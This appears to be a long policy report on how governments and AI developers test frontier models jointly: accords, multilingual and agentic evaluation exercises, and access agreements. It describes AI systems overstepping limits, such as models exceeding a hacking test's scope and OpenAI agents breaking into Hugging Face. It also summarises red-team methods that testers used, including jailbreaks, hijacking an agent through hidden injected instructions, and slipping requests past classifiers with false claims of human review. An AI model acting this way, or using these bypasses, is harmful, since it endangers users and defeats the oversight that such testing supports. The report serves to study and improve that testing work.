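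Trump preferred a voluntary agreement with American companies. On 29 September he and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

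The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
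- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The Accord has no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it does not settle who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. It also does not specify a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so clean reports from different companies' auditors may not mean the same thing. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could make the reports easier to compare.

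Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to the companies signing them and open to public verification. The Accord has few signatories and suits them fairly well. It is not very precise, because it does not specify the auditors' standards. The public can verify little, because the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. The signatories wrote that their measures would give "the public confidence that the technology is operating as intended", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Unless the auditors' reports are public, people outside the company will have to trust it to disclose bad news.

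The understanding that Trump reached with President Xi Jinping of China in Shenzhen on 19 November is even harder to check. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both sides had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. But neither government put this in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese news agency Xinhua's broader version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control".

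TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the governments have yet to decide which operations count as major, and that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Testing models would not show whether either country was complying, because an army could use the same model with or without a human in charge. Whether a person decides to launch an attack depends on orders and command procedures, which armed forces keep secret. For now the understanding is mainly a starting point for further talks.

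### What others built on the declarations

The best argument for declarations is that an institute with no legal power to demand a model can at least remind a company or an allied government of what it signed. Around the Bletchley summit, several companies agreed to let the UK's institute test their models before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Six months later, in the Seoul Declaration, governments called for a larger network of institutes, as described in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy. It is less clear that the declarations led to the creation of the institutes. The British government hosted the first summit and founded the first institute, which it might well have done without a declaration.

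The Seoul commitments also gave companies and lawmakers a shared concept to debate, the safety framework, and two jurisdictions have since written it into their rules. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework. California requires large developers to publish one and can fine them up to $1 million for violating it, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. When the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments in 2024, he said they would need regulation behind them, and these rules partly provide it. However, the risk of fines may lead companies to promise less in their frameworks.

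Written commitments have also helped critics, who could catch Anthropic and Google DeepMind weakening their promises because the promises were written down. But this kind of criticism falls hardest on companies that promise something. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, so critics can't accuse either company of breaking them.

### Whether declarations lead to testing

The White House commitments offer some evidence on whether companies that sign declarations go on to give testers access or use the declarations to keep testers out. All 16 companies promised to work towards sharing information about risks with governments. By the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues could credit only OpenAI and Anthropic with doing so. Both earned that credit by signing agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, direct access to their models.

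For those two companies, testing was a way of keeping the promise. The other 14 had produced no public evidence of sharing anything comparable more than a year after most of them signed. A declaration can help bring about testing, but it doesn't seem to be enough on its own.

The Accord could either help or hinder government oversight. Its signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, and common standards could make private auditors' findings useful to public testers. But the companies could use their auditors' work to argue that governments need not test the models themselves. Some company leaders have asked for more than the Accord provides. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for common international standards for measuring capabilities, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for evaluation and verification systems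 that states could use, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

Testing also depends on a decision about how much risk is acceptable. A tester can measure how often a model breaks into a simulated company network, but somebody has to decide how often is too often. At Seoul the companies promised to make such decisions in advance, yet all twelve frameworks scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could verify. Even with an accurate test result, a tester who compares a model with one of these frameworks may be unable to tell whether the company has kept its promise.

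## How several governments learn to get the same test result

A government can rely on another government's test of a model only if it has some reason to think its own staff would have got the same result. In late 2024, the Network's members began checking whether their results would match. In the first attempt, three institutes gave one model the same school mathematics questions and got scores more than five percentage points apart.

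### The pilot of November 2024

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot in the weeks before the Network's first meeting. They chose Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone could download, so they did not need Meta's help. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the aim was to learn how to test together. Members knew two of the three tests were probably too easy to reveal much about the model.

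One test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. All three institutes first showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight. The other test was SQuAD 2.0, in which the model reads a passage and answers questions about it, including some that the passage does not answer. Its F1 score combines two measures of accuracy.

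| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, % correct | 96.2 (89.9 before debugging) | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

To find out why Singapore's first GSM8K score was so low, the teams exchanged code and output logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text the model could write. If the model runs out of space before it reaches its answer, or the software picks out the wrong number, a correct solution can count as a mistake. After the teams aligned their methods, Singapore's score for the same model rose by 6.3 points.

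The teams looked for errors after they had seen the scores, and an unusual score attracts the most suspicion. If two institutes had made the same mistake, the third might have "corrected" a sound result to match theirs. As a partial remedy, members discussed writing down the method before testing and agreeing in advance how to report negative results.

The SQuAD 2.0 scores differed because the institutes had deliberately prompted the model in different ways, not because of an error. The British gave it basic instructions and no examples, the Singaporeans gave it basic instructions and four examples, and the Americans had it reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The American score was more than nine points above the British one. Each score describes the model's performance under one method, so which one a government should use depends on whether it wants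 to know what the model can do at its best or what an ordinary user would get from it.

Only the American institute ran the third test, which covered fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, so the test itself may have caused part of the gap. Members concluded that they needed native speakers and built the next exercise around them.

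### Ten languages in February 2025

The second exercise tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. Members started with 699 English prompts. Of these, 251 were jailbreaking attempts, meant to trick a model into ignoring its instructions, and 148 concerned private information. The rest covered intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Members translated all or part of the set into each of nine languages, including French, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu.

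Singapore ran the prompts on two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A judge model, an AI model that scores another model's answers, marked each response acceptable or unacceptable. Members' own language experts then marked the responses again, and the experts' decision stood wherever the two disagreed.

On average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which. Results in other languages were generally a little worse than in English, and safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreaking prompts acceptably. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

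The judge model was much less reliable in some languages than in others. It disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. In the most common kind of disagreement, the tested model opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, and the judge model accepted the answer because of the warning. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's lock of hair. The tested model explained what the test would need and recommended legal advice. The judge model rated this acceptable, but the human marker thought it helped the user do something wrong.

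These disagreements give governments a practical reason to depend on each other. An institute without Telugu speakers could unknowingly publish an incorrect score from a judge model.

Even after fixing every bug in their tests, two governments could still disagree about whether the same response was acceptable, because they apply different standards. Canada's team marked the Cantonese responses by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that some prompts written to test malicious use were no longer valid tests.

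Japan and Australia ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests independently, on slightly different computing set-ups. This was the closest the exercise came to a replication, but the main findings include no comparison of their scores with Singapore's. The published results come from a single run in each language, after repeated trial runs that the team judged consistent enough.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that, in a separate strand, the UK tested Mistral Large's hacking ability. The UK gave the model ten attempts at each of the 40 tasks in Cybench, a public test set, and at each of 13,000 prompts from a benchmark France had developed for internal use. This time members agreed on the prompts beforehand and used the same British software, Inspect, so they spent less time reconciling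 results. France took a small risk by sharing its benchmark, because a test loses much of its value if developers can train models on its questions.

### Agents in July 2025

The third exercise tested models as agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. It lists participants from every Network member except the United States, although the hacking tests used code that the American institute had written.

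Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two models simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as retrieving another person's chat history. Others were harmless requests, but the agent would come across a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a third party. In others, a harmless request could go wrong if the agent was careless. For example, an agent asked to post a file of tweets might publish a password that one of them contained.

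The stronger model passed about 46% of tasks on average, and the weaker one about 23%. These rates look alarming partly because of the scoring rules. An agent passed a malicious task only by refusing outright, and it could fail a harmless one by refusing or, in some cases, by not managing to use the tools. In the English-language tests, about 30% of harmless tasks ended in a technical failure.

A model could also appear safe because it was less capable. The weaker model leaked sensitive information less often in Farsi than in English, but Canada's team suspected that this was because it was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi. The team expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they became better at the language.

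Judge models did worse than in the conversational tests. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human markers on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. The averages were about 23% and 28%, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. The judge models were usually too lenient. For example, they classed one task as harmless even though it told an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account.

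The numbers are also imprecise. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 46%, chance alone could shift the result by about eight percentage points either way. Seah and colleagues ran the test only once for each model and language. They also do not name the models, so nobody outside the exercise can repeat it exactly. They recommend paying more attention to patterns of behaviour than to exact scores.

The UK led the strand on hacking. Teams from the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office first ran the same tests to make sure their set-ups matched. Each team then changed one setting at a time, such as the wording of the prompt, the tools available or the amount of text an agent could produce. Most changes made little difference. Doubling the text limit, for example, brought almost no extra successes.

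This seems to contradict the pilot, in which a text limit contributed to a gap of several points. The likely explanation is that a limit matters a great deal when it is too low and hardly at all once it is high enough. An institute can find out whether its limit is high enough only by trying several.

The hacking strand also exposed a type of error that joint testing can miss. One task told agents to use a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", and four of one agent's ten attempts failed as a result. Every institute that used the task would have the same mistake, so comparing their scores would not reveal it. A search for error messages suggested that faults in the test environment had affected 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's.

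Having nine participants did not prevent mistakes in the write-up either. The detailed analysis found that raising the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, hurt the performance of Model E but not Model F. The list of key findings swaps the two models, and the British summary repeats the error. The stronger model's English pass rate also differs, at 57.1% in Canada's contribution and 60% in France's.

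### How measurement laboratories do it

National laboratories that maintain standards for units such as the kilogram and the volt have a much more developed way of relying on each other's work. In October 1999, their directors began signing an arrangement of the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999).

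Under the arrangement, laboratories first take part in a "key comparison", in which they all measure the same quantity, often by sending an object from one laboratory to the next. The organisers work out a reference value from the results. Each laboratory's published "degree of equivalence" is the distance between its value and the reference, together with the uncertainty of that distance.

As well as doing well in a comparison, a laboratory has to show that it has a sound quality-control system for its routine work. It can get accreditation from an outside body or submit its own system for review, and other laboratories may visit to check. It then declares what it can measure and how precisely. A joint committee reviews these claims before they go into a public database. Participating laboratories recognise one another's certificates only for the quantities and ranges listed there.

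The arrangement works without a treaty or legal obligations, and each laboratory remains solely responsible for its own measurements. It does not necessarily commit a country's regulators, though NSAI's *The essential points of the BIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement (MRA)*, a summary from Ireland's standards body, describes it as a foundation for wider agreements on trade and regulation. According to BIPM's *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021), the arrangement covered 258 institutes by January 2021. The Network's lack of legal power need not stop its members from doing something similar.

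The arrangement is weaker evidence that comparisons can create trust where there was none. According to its text, confidence in measurements was already widespread, and the aim was to extend and strengthen it.

Laboratories often judge whether two results agree by calculating a normalised difference:

|x₁ − x₂| ÷ √(U₁² + U₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the results, and U₁ and U₂ are their uncertainties, usually set wide enough to give about 95% confidence. A value of 1 or less counts as agreement. For the British and American GSM8K scores, the calculation is

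|94.8 − 96.4| ÷ √(0.6² + 0.5²) = 1.6 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 2.05.

Judged by the published ± figures, the two institutes still disagreed after the debugging, but the pilot's organisers never defined those figures. GSM8K's standard test set has 1,319 questions, which gives a standard error of about 0.6 points for a score of 94.8% and 0.5 for 96.4%. These match the published figures, so each ± is probably one standard error. A 95% range would be about twice as wide, which would reduce the normalised difference to about 1.02, almost exactly at the threshold for agreement.

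Even that figure may be too generous. The formula treats the two errors as independent, but a standard error here mainly reflects chance in which questions were included. Both institutes used the same test, so they shared most of that chance, and a gap of 1.6 points, or about 21 questions, is more likely to come from a difference in method. The difference could be in the worked examples, since the American and Singaporean institutes used the same ones and finished only 0.2 points apart. Comparing the British and American answers question by question would show much more than the formula can.

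For SQuAD 2.0, the British and American scores have a normalised difference of 18.8, or 9.4 with the uncertainties doubled. The published uncertainties leave out the choice of prompt, which mattered far more than chance. A measurement laboratory would have to include every important known source of error. An AI institute that did the same would often have to report much larger uncertainties.

An AI model also has no obvious reference value. The kilogram's definition does not depend on who is weighing, but a model's score on a reading test depends partly on how the tester prompts it. Institutes can agree on a score under a stated method, or on the best score anyone has achieved.

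Under the second option, a government needs more trust to accept a reassuring result than an alarming one. If Japan's institute gets a model to carry out a cyber-attack and shares the full record, Canada can see that the model is capable of it. If the attempt fails, Canada has to trust that the institute's staff tried hard enough.

### The practices members have agreed on

In February 2026 the Network published eight areas of consensus, several of which match lessons from the exercises. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, then choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use. The differences on SQuAD 2.0 show why this matters. The AI Security Institute also lists checking transcripts for faults, reporting uncertainty and considering different languages and cultures. Members had not agreed on how to test whole AI systems rather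 than just models, or on whether every test needs a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm.

The members do not all want the same thing from this work. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the United States aims to promote practices that encourage innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that CAISI will keep advocating for US interests in the Network. Countries with different aims can still share a scoring method, but agreeing on one also means deciding whose method becomes the standard.

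*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is more detailed. It builds on a NIST document and is meant for outside evaluators, who may be private firms. Under the guidance, evaluators comparing models should always score answers the same way, but they may prompt each model differently to see its best performance, since a prompt that suits one model can make another perform worse.

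That freedom could let evaluators adjust their prompts until they get the score they want. The guidance therefore recommends dividing the questions into separate sets: a handful for early exploration, usually 70–80% for tuning the method and 20–30% for the final score. Evaluators should not look at the final set while tuning. They should keep full logs and record the model version, the company hosting it, the exact code and the settings they used. They should also compare a sample of any judge model's decisions with human ones.

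With these records, a second institute could trace an error like Singapore's. One recommendation is that evaluators check whether early results roughly match the developer's published scores or other evaluations, and investigate any large gap. This is a sensible way to catch a faulty copy of a model, but it could bias evaluators toward agreeing with the developer if they look hard for mistakes only when their results differ from the developer's.

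The guidance leaves out much of what governments most want to know. It does not cover how to interpret results, or tests of safeguards, of agents, of how models tend to behave, or of how much models help people cause harm. The AI Security Institute reports that members plan to work on agents next.

### Whether any state accepts another's result

Agreements between two countries are the most natural place to look for mutual recognition. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* records that the British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. Joint testing lets each side watch the other work, but it is different from accepting a result the other produced alone.

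The UK signed a memorandum with Australia on 25 May 2026. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* describes plans to share information about advanced models, develop good testing practice and possibly exchange staff. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources noted that its own institute was still being set up, so Australia may have to rely on British findings for a while, whether or not it trusts them.

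In October 2026 the UK and Canada renewed a partnership from 2024. Under the earlier agreement, the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*, they promised secondments and shared computing resources. The new agreement goes further on secrecy by allowing sensitive reports to be shared through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes both countries. On testing, the two governments commit only to exploring "coordinated evaluation activities", according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). They also want common standards that allow "recognition" of good security practices, which is different from recognition of test results.

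Australia and Canada have published the full text of their agreement, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026). It allows for joint research and information exchange, and gives the two countries 180 days to draw up a work plan. It isn't legally binding, provides no money and doesn't authorise sharing classified information. No clause commits either country to accept the other's test results.

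There seems to be no public case of a government formally accepting another's evaluation of an AI model in place of its own. Informal reliance is more likely. After UK AISI evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from its work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Some of those countries may well have acted on the British findings. But a government with no testers of its own does so out of necessity, whereas a measurement laboratory chooses to recognise a foreign certificate.

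### What the exercises show about trust

The exercises give fairly good evidence of trust between the institutes' technical staff. France shared an internal benchmark. Singapore's team let colleagues from two other governments read its code, and the Network then published the faulty score next to the corrected one. A team that expected its partners to exploit such a mistake would probably have tried to keep it private.

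The institutes also repeated less of each other's work over time. In the pilot, three of them ran the same two tests. In the second exercise, Singapore ran the multilingual tests for everyone, and two other institutes repeated one language each. In the third, Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's marking of the English answers, while the marking in each of the other languages depended mainly on the team responsible for that language.

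This is the pattern one would expect if good results had built trust, but the institutes may also have divided up the nine or ten languages to save work and money. They also kept checking. In the hacking strand, three of them ran the same baseline tests before they trusted their set-ups to match. The record also can't separate the effect of the results from the effect of spending time together, because the experts who were reconciling their scores during the pilot also met every week.

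Very little was at stake in these exercises. A wrong Telugu score from Singapore would not have led any government to approve a dangerous model. Kydd's argument about small stakes applies here, since even a partner who would be unreliable in a crisis has no reason to misbehave in such an exercise. The absence of the United States from the third exercise is also a warning that good relations between technical staff do not guarantee that a government will keep taking part.

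The exercises provide much less evidence about developers. Most of the models were open to anyone, so testing them required no cooperation from the companies that made them. The later reports do not show which model got which score, so readers cannot use them to judge a particular company. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes warned in February 2025 against treating the results as evidence that a model was unsafe or fit for release. The exercises also did not check whether developers fixed the weaknesses that testers found. Checking this would require naming the company, testing the model again and usually obtaining access that the company controls, as when an institute tests an unreleased model.

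Agreed methods could still affect developers indirectly. A company that dislikes one institute's finding can blame the institute's method, but that excuse is less convincing if ten governments have endorsed the method. So far, though, the guidance mainly covers automated tests of ability. A dispute over whether a model is safe to release would more likely be about its safeguards or its behaviour as an agent, and members have not yet agreed on how to test those.

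## How developers and testers exchange access for findings

An institute that wants to test an unreleased model has to get it from the developer, and if the developer can refuse, the two have to bargain. The developer exposes its secrets and may have to delay a launch, and in exchange it learns about flaws from people who know things it doesn't. Anthropic and OpenAI made this bargain with the American institute in 2024, and testers have since found flaws that both companies fixed. It is less clear how much testers can publish against a developer's wishes.

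### One test from agreement to publication

Anthropic and OpenAI signed their agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) adds that the American institute planned to work with its British counterpart on feedback to both companies. Signing committed the companies to little because the arrangement was voluntary. They gained government expertise in subjects such as weapons and hacking, and some public credit for accepting outside scrutiny. The institutes gained access to the companies' models, but came to depend on companies that could withdraw.

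The form of access matters as much as the agreement. UK AISI had tested an earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet by June 2024 and passed its results to the Americans. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a blog post that quotes Anthropic's account of the test, infers that UK AISI got the shallowest possible access, since Anthropic would probably have mentioned anything deeper. A test with such limited access can miss dangerous abilities that users, who have more time, find later.

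Deeper access gives outsiders more of a company's secrets, and some of those outsiders also work with its competitors. Outsiders can also be careless or get hacked. The nonprofit evaluator METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers had stolen a key to models that were already public, and had later probed its systems. It believes they got nothing sensitive. Models can also go beyond the scope of a test, as UK AISI reported to OpenAI that summer after a hacking test. Developers therefore try to control the setting. In July 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, each sent a researcher to OpenAI, where they worked under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

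In autumn 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that staff began with a trial run on a separate set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults that might lower the model's performance. They then corrected their prompts and tools and ran the full tests, but still found a few bugs when they reviewed the results. Each institute ran its own tests, though the two worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings. This kept the results more independent than a single shared test would have.

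The institutes then tested OpenAI's o1, which was released on 5 December. The version they received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. They adjusted their prompts and gave the agent simple ways to recover from errors, but warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher. Tests of an early version can therefore underestimate the final model.

These scores come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*:

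| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice" hacking tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The institutes compared o1 with the upgraded Sonnet and the three models they had earlier compared Sonnet with. The best score among those four should therefore have stayed about the same in both reports, which were published a month apart. It did on the American hacking challenges and the British software tasks, but it moved by eight to eleven points on the other three measures. The institutes may have changed their tools or their choice of tasks, and chance may explain part of the difference. Anyone who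 compared the two reports directly would have seen 36% for both Sonnet and o1 on the British hacking tasks and thought them equal, but o1 was ten points behind the best model tested alongside it.

Both companies received the findings before they released their models, but NIST's summaries do not record whether either company changed anything.

The public waited longer for the results, which the institutes published four weeks after launch for Sonnet and 13 days after launch for o1. The British institute withheld its biology findings both times. OpenAI mentioned the tests in the document that accompanied o1, but left out the results. In their Sonnet report, the institutes warned readers not to take the results as an indication that any model was safe or appropriate for release.

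Anthropic kept cooperating after the institutes published an unflattering finding about Sonnet. Using publicly available jailbreaks, the American testers got past its built-in safeguards in most cases, and the British testers found that they could do so routinely. But the institutes added that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other AI systems, so no competitor gained much from the news. A finding that embarrassed Anthropic alone would have been a harder test of the relationship. The o1 test did not cover safeguards, and NIST gives no reason. The institutes may have lacked time, or OpenAI may have had a say in the choice.

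### Flaws that testers found and companies repaired

On 12 September 2025 both companies published accounts of what the institutes had found since. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI found two security flaws, and at first thought they were useless to attackers because of OpenAI's other protections. The testers then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. This attack worked about half the time, and could have let a sophisticated attacker control the systems the agent could reach and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

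UK AISI spent longer on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. From May 2025, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased versions of those safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, internal policies, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that would have banned the testers' accounts. The teams met roughly once a week, and UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by fixing its policy enforcement or retraining its filters.

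Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that both bodies tested several versions of its constitutional classifiers, which are filters meant to detect attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The testers found weaknesses before and after release, though Anthropic gave no total. For example, they got harmful requests past an early version by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed them, or by disguising the text. In one case, Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching only the flaw the testers had found.

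These repairs are good evidence of trust in the sense of accepted vulnerability. A company that turns off its account bans relies on the testers not to abuse the freedom, and testers who hand over a working attack rely on the company to fix the flaw it exploits. Anthropic's redesign is probably stronger evidence than OpenAI's one-day repair, because it took more work and a careless company would have been more tempted to avoid it.

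But the companies wrote these accounts and could choose which successes to report. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the in-depth access and calls the collaboration successful, but adds no findings of its own. The figure of "more than a dozen" reports is also hard to interpret because nobody knows how many flaws remain. UK AISI's overall judgement, as reported by OpenAI, is more informative. UK AISI judged that, by the end, an attack that defeated the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker.

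Developers and testers also want nearly the same thing when the problem is a security flaw, because no company wants attackers to control its customers' computers. Their interests diverge when a finding would delay a profitable launch or suggests that the company broke a promise. The accounts from 2025 include neither kind of finding.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. According to NIST, the new agreements cover tests before and after release, support testing in classified environments, and allow evaluators from across the government to take part. Classified testing lets evaluators use secret knowledge about weapons without making it public, but it also makes their work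 harder for other governments to check.

The purposes of the agreements have also widened. NIST wants them to give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". An agency measuring its country's lead over other countries has a reason to withhold some results from them, including its partners in the Network.

Microsoft signed with the British too. Its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* calls rigorous testing "essential to building trust and confidence in advanced AI systems". This is trust in a product, which a company can want for commercial reasons whether or not governments trust the company. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Microsoft also planned to share its testing priorities and methods with other countries' institutes through the Network.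 If it does, those institutes will get information directly from a developer instead of waiting for the British or US government to share it.

### What to pass on to other governments

The British and American institutes know much more about unreleased models than most Network members do, and people disagree about how much the two institutes should share. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, suggests asking whether a useful piece of information contains a company's secrets, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security.

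If the answer to both is no, the institutes should share it with all members by default. This default covers testing standards, software, definitions of an AI incident and lessons about how to run an institute. Thurnherr would have the institutes decide case by case whether to share detailed testing methods and results for models already released. They should not share unreleased models or pre-release test results with the Network, although they might still share them with a close ally.

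Thurnherr would hold back the results that would most help an ally prepare for a new model, because companies might stop confiding in an institute that shared too widely. The institute could then lose the access that made its findings worth sharing. Thurnherr also sees benefits in openness, including as a confidence-building measure, because it would show other countries that Britain and the United States take their responsibility for shared risks seriously. But institutes that share everything may end up with the same methods and blind spots.

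By contrast, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), argues that evaluators should be as open as possible and deliberately withhold only particular details. They should always publish a test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest. They should nearly always publish the uncertainty too. They should withhold questions about making weapons, instructions for defeating safeguards, and test questions that developers could use for training.

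ISED would also give developers a full account of any vulnerability and the public enough detail to understand the result. It includes the Network's members among the bodies that could securely receive jailbreaking methods. Thurnherr is more cautious about sharing these methods, since a leak would help attackers.

The disagreement arises partly because Britain and the United States would risk the companies' cooperation by being more open, while other members would gain most of the knowledge. Canada's proposal works well for reporting that a safeguard failed, because an ally can act on the warning without learning how to defeat the safeguard. It works less well for reporting that a safeguard held, because the details that would show how hard the testers tried to break it are often dangerous to share.

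### Whether testers can afford to be blunt

A tester who needs the company's permission to test again has a reason to soften its findings. Araujo and colleagues noted in 2024 that the first institutes' close relationship with industry had been productive but might affect their impartiality. There seems to be no public case of a government institute softening a finding to keep its access, but outsiders would struggle to detect one because they see only the final text.

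A developer can also shape the result without editing the text, by choosing which model to supply and for how long, or by declining to supply it. For example, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI before releasing the model in 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

METR has tried several ways of making a company's influence visible. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, staff member Lucas Sato listed what METR had redacted, including some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and wrote that the redactions did not affect the conclusions. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by a model, it read the full version and publicly assessed the company's redactions, including their scope and justification (METR, 2026). When it reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated AI research, it published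 both its original verdict and the one it reached after learning what Anthropic planned to change, which let readers compare the two (METR, 2026).

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) applied a similar rule to the participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that the redactions contained nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. This is useful to a government that can't see the redacted material, though the government still has to trust METR's statement.

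Such disclosures also depend on what the company will accept. In the summer 2026 pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, so readers had to trust their account of the flaws. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not reveal what it had redacted, CNA reported. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, so readers had to take the company's word for it.

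### What private evaluators obtained in late 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and details of the attack caused alarm. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with roughly an employee's access. Both companies also signed the White House Accord that month, which calls for outside checks on their safety controls. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI linking its new assessments to that commitment.

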